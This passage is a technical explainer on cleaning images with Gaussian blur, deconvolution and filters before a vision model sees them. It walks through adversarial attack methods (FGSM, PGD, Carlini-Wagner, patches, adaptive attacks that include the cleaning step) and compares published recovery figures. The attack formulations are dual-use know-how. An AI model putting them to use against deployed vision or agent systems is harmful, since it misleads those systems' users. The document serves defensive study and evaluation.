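# Cleaning images before a model sees them: Gaussian blur, deconvolution and segmentation against adversarial perturbations

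## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning them first

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a computer-vision model give a wrong answer about it. The alteration can be so faint that a person sees nothing unusual. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers, and researchers have since proposed many defences. Many of these change the model, often by training it on attacked images. Others leave the model unchanged and process every image before it reaches the model. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels to suppress noise, deconvolution tries to undo a blur, and segmentation divides the image into regions so that the defender can find and remove artefacts.

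This kind of processing takes little computing time. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, measured 0.15 milliseconds per image for a Gaussian blur, compared with 390 to 844 milliseconds for the networks that follow it. Such processing also needs no retraining, so a defender can put it in front of almost any model. Whether it works depends a good deal on how the attacker altered the image.

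### Images, perturbations and budgets

A model receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the widely used Inception v3 classifier, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 268,203 numbers in total. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level, and software often rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A classifier f takes the array x, computes a probability for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest probability, written f(x).

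The attacker adds a second array of the same shape, the perturbation δ, so that the model receives x + δ. The attacker tries to keep δ small, and three measures of its size are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The perturbation budget ε is usually a limit on the L∞ norm, written as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1, every value may rise or fall by at most 8 grey levels, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This budget doesn't limit how many values change. If all 268,203 of them change by the full 8 levels, the L∞ norm is still 0.031, but the L2 norm is about 16.

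Published budgets need careful comparison because pixel scales vary. Mukta and colleagues rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, so their ε of 0.01 is about 1.3 grey levels, whereas on a scale from 0 to 1 it would be about 2.6. Very small budgets can be enough. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner report making Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one grey level.

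An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer. The distinction also applies to models that answer in text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows a targeted attack that makes such a model mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

### How attackers compute δ

Most attacks adapt the method used to train the model. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on image x when the correct label is y. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

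The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of that entry shows whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss. FGSM then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that values pushed outside the valid range, 0 to 255 in an 8-bit image, have to be clipped back into it.

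Projected gradient descent (PGD) extends FGSM from one step to many smaller ones. It starts from a random point within the budget ε, moves each value by α along the sign of the gradient, clips any change larger than ε back to that limit, and repeats with a new gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. This is a well-supported conjecture, and PGD has become a standard test.

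Minimal-change attacks turn the problem round. Instead of doing the most damage within a fixed budget, they look for the smallest δ that produces the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

where g is a function that falls to zero or below exactly when the model outputs the attacker's class, and the constant c sets how much weight that goal has against the size of δ. The attacker searches for the smallest c that still works. An extra parameter, κ, demands a margin of confidence in the wrong answer. With κ at zero, the search has no reason to push the image any further than the point where the answer flips.

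An image that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes may cross back after almost any disturbance, while a PGD image that uses the full perturbation budget will often lie deeper in the wrong class. A high recovery rate against Carlini-Wagner images with κ = 0 is therefore weaker evidence for a cleaning defence than the same rate against PGD images.

### Patches, and attacks that are blurs

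The perturbations so far are small changes spread over the whole image. An adversarial patch is a visible, localised region whose pixel values have no limit. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replace part of the image outright, which one can write as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is the patch and the mask m equals 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. They optimise p over many images, positions, rotations and sizes at once, so the same patch works in scenes that the attacker has never seen. In their demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% once a printed sticker lay beside the fruit. A budget such as 8/255 has no bearing here, since inside the patch a value may go from black to white. What limits the attacker is area.

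A third kind of attack blurs the image instead of adding a pattern to it. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, replace each pixel with a weighted average of other pixels and choose the weights to raise the loss. The weights at each pixel sum to one, and the attack limits how many can be nonzero. The result resembles added noise when each pixel has its own weights, but looks like ordinary motion blur when all pixels of the main object share one set of weights and all pixels of the background share another. The difference δ = x′ − x can still be computed, but it consists of the picture's own content in the wrong place, so a filter designed to remove foreign noise has little to remove.

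### What a cleaning step has to achieve

A cleaning step is any operation T that the defender applies before the model, so that the system computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x). The model must give the correct answer y both for an attacked image, f(T(x + δ)) = y, and for an unattacked one, f(T(x)) = y. An operation that leaves the image unchanged preserves every correct answer but stops no attack. Painting the whole image grey removes every perturbation, but it also removes the content the model needs to recognise the image.

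Neither condition requires T(x + δ) to look like x, and a small example shows why appearance is a poor guide. It builds on the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues use to explain adversarial images. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels on the scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose the clean image scores +1. The attacker changes each pixel by ε = 8/255, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3.14, to −2.14, which means "dog".

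If a cleaning step halves the perturbation at every pixel and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, no pixel is more than 4 grey levels from its original value. Visually, this is a good result, but the total is 1 − 1.57 = −0.57, so the model still classifies the image as "dog". The perturbation has to fall below about 2.5 grey levels for the classification to return to "cat".

The same thing happens in real networks, even though they are not linear. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a denoising network to bring attacked images as close as possible, pixel by pixel, to the originals. For attacks with ε = 16/255 that did not take the denoiser into account, it cut the distance to the originals from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but Inception v3's accuracy on the attacked images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A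 cruder denoiser left the images more than twice as far from the originals, at 0.0360, yet raised accuracy to 36.7%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. Liao and colleagues attributed the first denoiser's failure to the small remaining perturbation, which grows from layer to layer until it changes the network's answer.

### The restoration model, and where δ fits in it

Blur, deconvolution and segmentation are much older than adversarial images. They belong to image restoration, where the textbook model of a damaged picture is

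y = k ∗ x + n

In this formula, y is the recorded picture (not a class label), x is the sharp scene, k is the blur kernel and n is noise. The star stands for convolution. The kernel is a small grid of weights, usually summing to one, and each pixel of k ∗ x is the average of the neighbourhood around it in x, weighted by k. If the camera was in focus and nothing moved, k has a 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere, so k ∗ x equals x.

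Gaussian blur reduces the noise term n by replacing each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, using bell-shaped weights. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel cancels in the average. Deconvolution tries to invert k to recover x from a smeared y. Segmentation handles what the formula leaves out, such as a sticker or a scratch, which is neither a blur of the scene nor noise over all of it. The defender marks the affected region and removes it or fills it in.

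An attacked image fits the formula only superficially. A small, spread-out perturbation δ takes the place of n, an attack like that of Guo and colleagues changes k, and a patch falls outside the formula. Restoration methods rely on n being random, but the attacker chooses δ. If nine neighbouring pixels have independent random noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels, the noise in their plain average has a standard deviation of only 8/3, or about 2.7 levels. If an attacker instead raises all nine pixels by 8 levels, their average is also 8 levels too high, so a blur that averages them removes none of the perturbation.

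The classifier also responds much less to random noise than to a chosen perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise with zero mean has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum. In the cat-and-dog example, moving each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, with equal probability, would typically shift the total by about 0.03. That is a hundredth of the shift caused by the chosen perturbation, which changes pixels by the same amount. So a filter's performance against random noise is weak evidence of how well it will work against δ.

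### Attackers who ignore the cleaning step and attackers who plan for it

In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes δ from the gradient of the model f alone, and the defender then applies T to the result. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the whole system, f(T(x + δ)), and looks for a δ that still works after cleaning. When T is a smooth operation such as a blur, the attacker needs to do little more than include T in the gradient calculation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, advise including preprocessing functions in the attack wherever possible.

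Papers use the term "white-box" for different kinds of attack. It should mean that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, but some papers use it for an attacker who knows the model's weights but nothing about the defence. Liao and colleagues call their test set white-box but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word. Mukta and colleagues describe their attacker as both white-box and non-adaptive.

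Each result in the following sections is labelled oblivious or adaptive, because the two kinds of result measure different things. An adaptive attacker can always use the oblivious δ, so accuracy under an oblivious attack is an upper bound on the defence's accuracy against the best adaptive attack with the same budget. The bound may be far too high, but it is still useful in practice when attackers reuse images they made for another system or cannot know about the cleaning step.

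Accuracy measured under an adaptive attack is also only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, though usually a lower one, because someone may yet find a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure.

### The measurements

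Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly with the cleaning step in place. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images, and it can be interpreted only if the attack and its budget are stated. Some papers instead report a defence success rate, the share of attacked images classified correctly after cleaning. This is the same measure as robust accuracy, but the choice of images can inflate it. Mukta and colleagues, for instance, test only on images that all their models classified correctly before the attack.

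Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that produce the output the attacker wanted. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, it equals 100% minus robust accuracy on the same images. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, so its success rate can be low even when many answers are still wrong after cleaning. For example, if an attack makes a model label a banana "toaster" and cleaning changes the label to "lampshade", the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong.

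Papers on filtering also report image quality, most often as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(M²/MSE) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference from the original. Halving the perturbation in the cat-and-dog example raises PSNR from 30 to 36 decibels, but the model's answer is still wrong. Across the cleaning settings that Mukta and colleagues tried against oblivious FGSM, the rank correlation between PSNR and recovery was −0.31 for one network and 0.09 for another, and neither was distinguishable from zero. With so few settings, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

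A small test by Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, shows the same pattern. They applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to 100 X-ray images that an oblivious multi-step attack had altered. The filter brought the images slightly closer to the originals, reducing the mean difference from 0.0161 to 0.0146, and the model classified 1% of them correctly. The filtered images had a PSNR of 80 decibels, which would ordinarily mean a near-perfect copy. The most likely explanation is a mismatch of scales, since setting M to 255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1 adds 48 decibels.

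## Gaussian blur and its standard deviation

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, so the pixel itself counts most and its neighbours count less the further away they are. The standard deviation σ sets the width of the curve in pixels. It is unrelated to the σ of Gaussian noise, which measures the size of random changes to pixel values. A larger σ removes more fine detail, including any fine detail in an adversarial perturbation.

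### The kernel and its cost

A neighbour that lies u pixels across and v pixels down from the pixel being replaced has the weight

G(u, v) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(u² + v²)/(2σ²))

The exponential gives the curve its shape, and the factor in front makes the weights add up to one over the whole plane, so a flat area keeps its brightness. Software evaluates the formula only at whole-pixel distances, and for a small σ those samples no longer add up to one. At σ = 0.3, they add up to 1.80, which would brighten the image by 80%. Dividing every weight by the total corrects this.

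Lindeberg (2023) explains in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* why image processing favours the Gaussian over other averages. Under some regularity assumptions, the Gaussian is the only kernel family for which a wider blur never raises a local maximum or lowers a local minimum, and two blurs in a row equal one larger blur.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the kernel splits into two one-dimensional curves:

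G(u, v) = g(u) · g(v), with g(u) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−u²/(2σ²))

Software can therefore blur along the rows and then along the columns, which gives the same image as a single pass with the square kernel. If the kernel reaches N pixels in each direction from its center, the single pass takes (2N + 1)² multiplications per pixel value and the two passes take 2(2N + 1) in total. For a 5×5 kernel, using two passes reduces the multiplications from 25 to 10 per pixel value, or from 6.7 million to 2.7 million for an Inception v3 input.

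The saving grows with the size of the kernel. In *Finding Fast Filters*, Ma, Adams and Ragan-Kelley (2026) work with a blur of σ = 40 and a radius of 200 pixels, where the count drops from 160,801 to 802. Even that is slow for interactive software, and they note that production systems often approximate the blur by applying a plain average three times. Cleaning steps use much smaller kernels, so speed is rarely a reason to choose one σ over another.

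### A row of pixels

With σ = 1 and two neighbours on each side, the exponential is 1 at the centre, 0.607 at a distance of one pixel and 0.135 at a distance of two. Dividing by the total of 2.484 gives the five weights

0.054, 0.244, 0.403, 0.244, 0.054

Suppose a row of grey pixels contains one bright pixel:

before: 100, 100, 100, 180, 100, 100, 100

after: 100, 104, 120, 132, 120, 104, 100

The blur has spread the extra 80 levels over five pixels without changing their sum. A second pass along the columns spreads them further, leaving the brightest pixel 13 levels above its surroundings.

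The same weights also soften the edge of an object:

before: 100, 100, 100, 180, 180, 180

after: 100, 104, 124, 156, 176, 180

An edge that spanned one pixel now spans four or five. The blur treats the bright pixel and the edge the same way because it uses no information about which of them belongs to the scene.

### Frequency response

Any image or perturbation is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a blur has a simple effect on each wave. If the brightness along a row of pixels varies as cos(ωx), where x is the position in pixels and ω is the frequency in radians per pixel, the wave repeats every 2π/ω pixels. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates between light and dark at every pixel, so it repeats every two pixels and has ω = π.

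The kernel is symmetric, so the neighbours n pixels to the left and right have the same weight wₙ. Since cos(ω(x − n)) + cos(ω(x + n)) = 2 cos(ωn) cos(ωx), each such pair contributes a multiple of the original wave. The output is thus the same wave multiplied by

H(ω) = w₀ + 2w₁ cos ω + 2w₂ cos 2ω + …

This factor is the frequency response. For the full Gaussian curve the sum becomes an integral, H(ω) = ∫ g(u) cos(ωu) du, whose derivative with respect to ω is −∫ u g(u) sin(ωu) du. Because u g(u) = −σ² g′(u), integration by parts turns this derivative into −σ²ω H(ω). The function that has this derivative and equals 1 at ω = 0 is

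H(ω) = exp(−σ²ω²/2)

| Pattern repeats every | ω | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | π | 0.29 | 0.007 | below 0.00001 |
| 4 pixels | π/2 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| 8 pixels | π/4 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 16 pixels | π/8 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 32 pixels | π/16 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Doubling σ moves every value down one row, because the blur's effect depends only on the product σω. No value of σ gives a sharp cut-off. A blur with σ = 1 removes nearly all of a pattern that repeats every two pixels, leaves 29% of one that repeats every four, and hardly affects one that repeats every 32. If a pattern varies both across and down the image, the fraction that remains is the product of the factors for the two directions.

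The actual kernel differs from the formula at high frequencies. At ω = π the five weights above give 0.403 − 0.488 + 0.109, or 0.023 with unrounded weights, which is three times the 0.007 in the table. Part of the difference comes from sampling the curve at whole pixels. On a pixel grid, a wave of frequency ω is indistinguishable from one of frequency 2π − ω, so their responses add, which doubles the value at ω = π to 0.014. Cutting off the tails accounts for the rest. The effect matters more with σ = 0.5, where the sampled kernel lets through 57% of the finest stripes instead of the formula's 29%.

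### Three perturbations with the same budget

Blur is linear, so blurring x + δ gives the blurred image plus the blurred perturbation. Its effect on δ therefore does not depend on the image. The three perturbations below each have a budget of 8/255 and pass through the 5×5 kernel with σ = 1.

If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels, independently of the others, a 5×5 Gaussian blur with σ = 1 reduces the noise's standard deviation from 8 levels to 2.3. A weighted average of independent values with equal variance has that variance times the sum of the squared weights. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, this sum is about 1/(4πσ²), or 0.080 at σ = 1. The standard deviation is therefore multiplied by the square root of 0.080, about 0.28, or by 0.29 with the 5×5 kernel.

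If the changes instead alternate between +8 and −8 like the squares of a chessboard, the pattern has ω = π in both directions. The blur multiplies it by 0.023 once in each direction, leaving changes of 0.004 of a grey level. If the software then rounds to whole grey levels, nothing remains of the pattern on a flat background.

Finally, an attacker could brighten a broad area smoothly by adding a Gaussian bump that is 8 levels high at its centre and has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Blurring one Gaussian with another adds their variances, here 100 and 1, so the bump's height falls to 100/101 of its original value, or 7.9 levels. A blur with σ = 2 would still leave 7.7 levels.

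The perturbation budget alone therefore hardly indicates how much of a perturbation a blur will remove. An attacker who knows this can choose a coarser pattern. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes this change in a backdoor attack, where the attacker plants a pattern in some training images so that the model later responds to it. Blurring with σ = 1 or 2 on a 3×3 kernel nearly eliminated the effect of a one-pixel checkerboard on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small images. A checkerboard with 2×2-pixel blocks, planted in more of the training images, recovered much of the effect. Under the 3×3 kernel with σ = 1, the coarser pattern keeps 20% of its height and the finer one keeps 0.9%.

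### The largest change never grows

However the attacker arranges δ, a Gaussian blur can't make its largest change any larger. Every blurred value of δ is an average with weights that are never negative and add up to one, so

|Σ wₙδₙ| ≤ Σ wₙ|δₙ| ≤ ε · Σ wₙ = ε

An average of numbers between −8 and 8 also lies between −8 and 8. This argument fails for filters with negative weights, such as the inverse of a blur.

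The guarantee limits the difference between the blurred attacked image and the blurred clean image, but not the distance from the original picture, which the blur itself alters. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, lists the largest change that each of several image transformations caused. For a 3×3 blur, it was about 76 grey levels with σ = 0.5 and 167 with σ = 1, while the attacker's budget was 8. Such large changes are unsurprising for images with sharp edges. With σ = 1, the blur darkens a single white pixel on a black background by 203 levels.

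A blur can also shrink the evidence for the correct answer as much as it shrinks the perturbation. Suppose the positive and negative weights in the linear cat-and-dog classifier alternate like a checkerboard, and the attack moves the total from +1 to −2.14. The perturbation δ follows the signs of the weights, so it is a checkerboard too. This classifier responds only to the checkerboard component of an image, so the 5×5 blur multiplies both the clean score and the attacker's contribution by about 0.0005. The total becomes about −0.001, which still means "dog".

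Blur corrects the network's answer when the perturbation is finer than the detail the correct answer depends on. Experiments are needed to show how often this holds for real networks, but there is some reason for caution. Lindeberg observes that deep networks often classify images by very fine texture, and he sees their sensitivity to adversarial perturbations as indirect support for this view. If he is right, the blur that removes δ also removes some of the detail the network uses.

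### Why σ needs a kernel size beside it

The Gaussian curve never reaches zero, so software has to cut it off. In his experiments, Lindeberg cuts off only a hundred-millionth of its weight, which means keeping nearly 6σ on each side, but he notes that a larger loss is often acceptable in practice. A common rule is to keep 3σ on each side, which gives a kernel of 19×19 pixels for σ = 3.

Published defences often truncate the kernel much closer to its centre. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) uses σ = 3 with a 9×9 kernel, and *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) uses σ = 1 with a 3×3 kernel. Both kernels end about 1.5σ from the centre and discard roughly a quarter of the full two-dimensional Gaussian's weight. Rescaling makes the remaining weights sum to one, but the kernel is still narrower than a full Gaussian with the same σ.

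The standard deviation of the weights themselves measures the true spread. Along one axis its square is

V = Σ n²wₙ

where n is the distance from the centre. For σ = 1 cut to three weights, 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274, the sum is 0.548 and the true spread is √0.548 = 0.74 pixels. For σ = 3 cut to nine weights, V is 4.96 and the true spread is 2.2 pixels. The table compares several such kernels by the share of each perturbation's height that they leave, or, for random noise, the share of its standard deviation.

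| Nominal σ | Kernel | True spread | Random noise | One-pixel checkerboard | Two-pixel checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3×3 | 0.46 | 64% | 33% | 62% |
| 1 | 3×3 | 0.74 | 35% | 0.9% | 20% |
| 2 | 3×3 | 0.80 | 33% | 7.7% | 13% |
| 1 | 5×5 | 0.96 | 29% | 0.05% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 9×9 | 2.2 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On a 3×3 kernel, raising σ from 1 to 2 hardly widens the blur, but it leaves about eight times as much of the one-pixel checkerboard. As σ grows, the nine weights approach a plain average, so the blur's actual spread cannot exceed 0.82 pixels. A plain average still leaves a ninth of the checkerboard, because five of the nine squares have one colour and four have the other.

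The full Gaussian with σ = 3 would reduce the contrast of stripes that repeat every six pixels to 0.7% of its original value. Sharply truncating the Gaussian to 9×9 pixels leaves 7% of the contrast and swaps the light and dark stripes.

Some papers give only the kernel size. *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Jalalpour and Feng, 2021) describes one of its baselines as Gaussian smoothing with a kernel size of 5. Depending on σ, the true spread of such a kernel could be anything up to 1.41 pixels. Papers that report the same σ, or the same kernel size, can therefore apply quite different blurs.

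For very small σ, the way the software computes the weights also matters. Lindeberg finds that sampling the curve at whole pixels works well above a σ of about 0.75 to 1, but gives kernels that are too narrow below that. Averaging the curve over each pixel does better at small σ but adds about 1/12 to the variance at larger ones. He prefers a third kernel, built from Bessel functions, whose true spread equals σ exactly. Its frequency response is exp(σ²(cos ω − 1)), so at σ = 1 it leaves 14% of the finest stripes, about six times as much as the five-weight kernel. A kernel's true spread therefore doesn't fully determine how it affects the finest patterns.

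### Repeated blurs and image resolution

A defender who finds one blur too weak may apply another. Frequency responses multiply when one filter follows another, and

exp(−σ₁²ω²/2) · exp(−σ₂²ω²/2) = exp(−(σ₁² + σ₂²)ω²/2)

Applying two Gaussian blurs in succession is equivalent to applying a single Gaussian blur whose variance, σ², is the sum of theirs. Blurs with σ = 3 and σ = 4 together equal one with σ = 5, and four passes with σ = 1 equal one with σ = 2. Truncated kernels are not exactly Gaussian, but their variances still add. The 3×3 kernel with nominal σ = 1 has a variance of only 0.548, so two passes have an actual standard deviation of √(2 × 0.548) = 1.05 pixels, close to the nominal value for one pass.

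Because σ is measured in pixels, its effect on the picture depends on the resolution. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a blur with σ = 1 covers the same share of the width as a blur with σ = 9.3 on a 299-pixel image. On the larger image, σ = 1 removes far less of the scene's detail but removes a one-pixel checkerboard just as thoroughly. Blurring would therefore sacrifice less detail for the same protection on large images if attackers used equally fine patterns at both resolutions, but they can also use broader patterns, which a larger image has room for.

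The effect of a blur also depends on whether the defender applies it before or after resizing the image. If the defender blurs a photograph 1,196 pixels wide with σ = 2 and then shrinks it to 299 pixels for the model, the blur has σ = 0.5 in the model's pixels. To reproduce a blur, a reader therefore needs σ, the kernel size and the resolution at which the defender applied it.

### Median and bilateral filters

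The median filter is one of two common alternatives that try to smooth an image without softening its edges. It replaces each pixel with the middle value in the window around it. A three-pixel window turns the row 100, 100, 100, 180, 100, 100, 100 into a row of 100s, but leaves an edge from 100 to 180 unchanged. The filter has no single frequency response, because its effect on a pattern depends on the image underneath. On a flat background, a 3×3 median leaves a one-pixel checkerboard of ±8 levels unchanged, since five of the nine pixels in each window share the centre's value. If the background brightens by 20 levels per pixel from left to right, the same filter swaps the light and dark squares. The 5×5 Gaussian with σ = 1 nearly erases the checkerboard in both cases. With either the median or the Gaussian, if no input pixel changes by more than ε, no output pixel does either.

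The bilateral filter multiplies each Gaussian weight by a second one that shrinks as the difference in brightness from the centre pixel grows. Pixels across a strong edge get little weight, so the edge survives, while small variations within a surface average out. Because the weights depend on the image, the filter has no fixed frequency response either, and it can enlarge a perturbation. For example, suppose a pixel of 100 has four neighbours at 70 and four at 130, all nine have the same distance weight, and the brightness weight has a standard deviation of 20 levels. The output is 100. If an attacker raises the centre pixel by 8, the brighter neighbours gain weight and the darker ones lose it, so the output rises by 14.

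Wang and colleagues use a Gaussian blur but vary its kernel from 3×3 to 9×9 according to a map of the image's edges, with larger kernels where there are few edges. Each output pixel is still a weighted average of the pixels around it, but a change to the image that alters the edge map also alters the blur.

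## Blur against attacks that ignore it

In published tests, recovery rates for Gaussian blur against oblivious attacks have ranged from zero to 97%. Recovery means that the model gives the correct answer again after the attacked image is blurred. Much of the range is due to differences in the attack, its budget and the width of the blur, but some of the lowest figures may come from faults in the experiments.

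### A strong blur on DINOv2

One of the best results comes from Belousov and colleagues, who compared blur with their own method. They attacked DINOv2, a network that converts an image into a general-purpose numerical description. Small networks called heads then use this description for different tasks, such as naming the main object or estimating each pixel's distance. The attacks had a budget of 3/255 and ran for 50 steps. The blur had σ = 3, but its 9×9 kernel cut off the tails of the Gaussian, so the actual spread was 2.2 pixels.

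The experiments also included two attacks that are harder to disrupt than PGD. MI-FGSM keeps part of the direction of earlier steps at each step, which makes its path steadier. The structure invariant attack (SIA) makes several copies of the image at each step, applies random changes such as resizing, flipping, rotation and noise to blocks of every copy, and averages the resulting gradients. This favours perturbations that survive processing in general, although SIA does not use the defender's blur.

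| Task and measure | Blur | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | no | 94.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Classification, accuracy | yes | 90.8% | 88.6% | 86.2% | 69.7% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | no | 79.3% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | yes | 71.2% | 69.4% | 68.1% | 57.5% |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | no | 0.55 | 6.41 | 6.28 | 4.11 |
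| Depth, error (lower is better) | yes | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Image retrieval, mean average precision | no | 84.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Image retrieval, mean average precision | yes | 82.1% | 81.6% | 80.1% | 75.1% |

The classification images come from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Every accuracy in that task is a multiple of 1/763, which suggests 763 test images. If so, blurring alone reduces the number of correct answers by 31. Attacking the images as well reduces it by another 17 with PGD or another 161 with SIA.

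Without the blur, SIA damages segmentation and depth estimation less than PGD does, but with the blur it damages them more. The damage an attack does to an undefended model is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does after cleaning.

Recovering accuracy doesn't always require removing the perturbation. Flipping an attacked image from left to right keeps every changed pixel value and every frequency in δ, yet it raised classification accuracy under PGD from 0% to 31.5% and retrieval from 0.5% to 82.0%. PGD apparently fits δ so closely to one arrangement of the image that rearranging it is often enough to defeat the attack. SIA includes flips in its gradients, and only 1.2% of classifications were correct after its images were flipped. The blur's 69.7% against SIA is therefore better evidence that blurring weakens perturbations than its 88.6% against PGD.

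Belousov and colleagues' own method dithers the image before applying the same blur. Dithering rounds each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With three levels per channel, the method reached 79.6% against SIA, ten points more than the blur alone. Against PGD it reached 89.0%, a gain of three images out of 763.

### The cost on unattacked images

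The same blur harms performance more on tasks that depend on fine detail. PaliGemma, which captions images and answers questions about them, receives 224-by-224-pixel images. Belousov and colleagues attacked its image encoder by pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from the output for the clean image, without targeting any particular question. They scored captions with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human-written captions.

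| Measure | Blur | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption score (SPICE) | no | 24.9 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| Caption score (SPICE) | yes | 18.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Yes/no questions, accuracy | no | 95.9% | 82.4% | 71.0% |
| Yes/no questions, accuracy | yes | 91.0% | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Number questions, accuracy | no | 72.7% | 50.3% | 32.4% |
| Number questions, accuracy | yes | 56.9% | 56.4% | 52.1% |
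| Other questions, accuracy | no | 77.1% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| Other questions, accuracy | yes | 66.9% | 66.3% | 61.5% |

On unattacked images, the blur lowers accuracy on number questions by 15.8 points, about three times its cost on yes/no questions. Under PGD, it raises accuracy on number questions by only 6.1 points. Whether the blur helps overall then depends on how often attacks occur. If it costs c points on unattacked images and gains g points on attacked ones, it raises average accuracy when the attacked share p satisfies

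p · g > (1 − p) · c, or p > c/(c + g)

For number questions under PGD, blurring improves average accuracy only if more than 15.8/(15.8 + 6.1), or 72%, of images carry an attack. For DINOv2's classification task, the threshold is 4.1/(4.1 + 88.6), or about 4%. If an operator expects one image in a hundred to carry an attack, blurring would lower average accuracy in both cases. This calculation treats every error as equally harmful, but an error that an attacker has chosen may do far more damage than an ordinary one.

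### Low recovery in an edge-vision study

Mukta and colleagues report much lower recovery for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two compact networks for cameras and other edge devices, which they compare with the larger ResNet50. They attacked 500 images with one-step FGSM, then applied blurs with σ = 0.5, 1 and 2 and several other filters. At the smallest budget, ε = 0.001, blur with σ = 2 recovered 29% of images on ResNet50, 18% on MobileNetV2 and 0.4% on EfficientNetB0. The first two percentages match 137 of 471 images and 80 of 454, so they appear to exclude images on which the attack failed.

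Mukta and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. Both compact networks use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels. But several of the study's own figures raise doubts about the setup.

The perturbation limit, ε = 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, is only 0.13 of a grey level, which would vanish if software rounded the image to whole levels. Yet a single step of this size reportedly fooled ResNet50 on 94% of images. The reported PSNR of 51.16 decibels is also inconsistent with this limit, since changing every value by 0.13 of a level gives 66 decibels. The lower figure is consistent with half of the values differing by one whole level, which would happen if the software cut off fractions instead of rounding, so that 119.87 became 119 while 120.13 became 120.

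The same assumption reproduces all eight PSNR values for ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 to within 0.2 decibels, provided that each ε corresponded to twice as many grey levels for ResNet50 as for MobileNetV2. At ε = 0.001, cutting off fractions would hide this difference. At the larger values of ε, ResNet50 would have faced larger perturbations than MobileNetV2.

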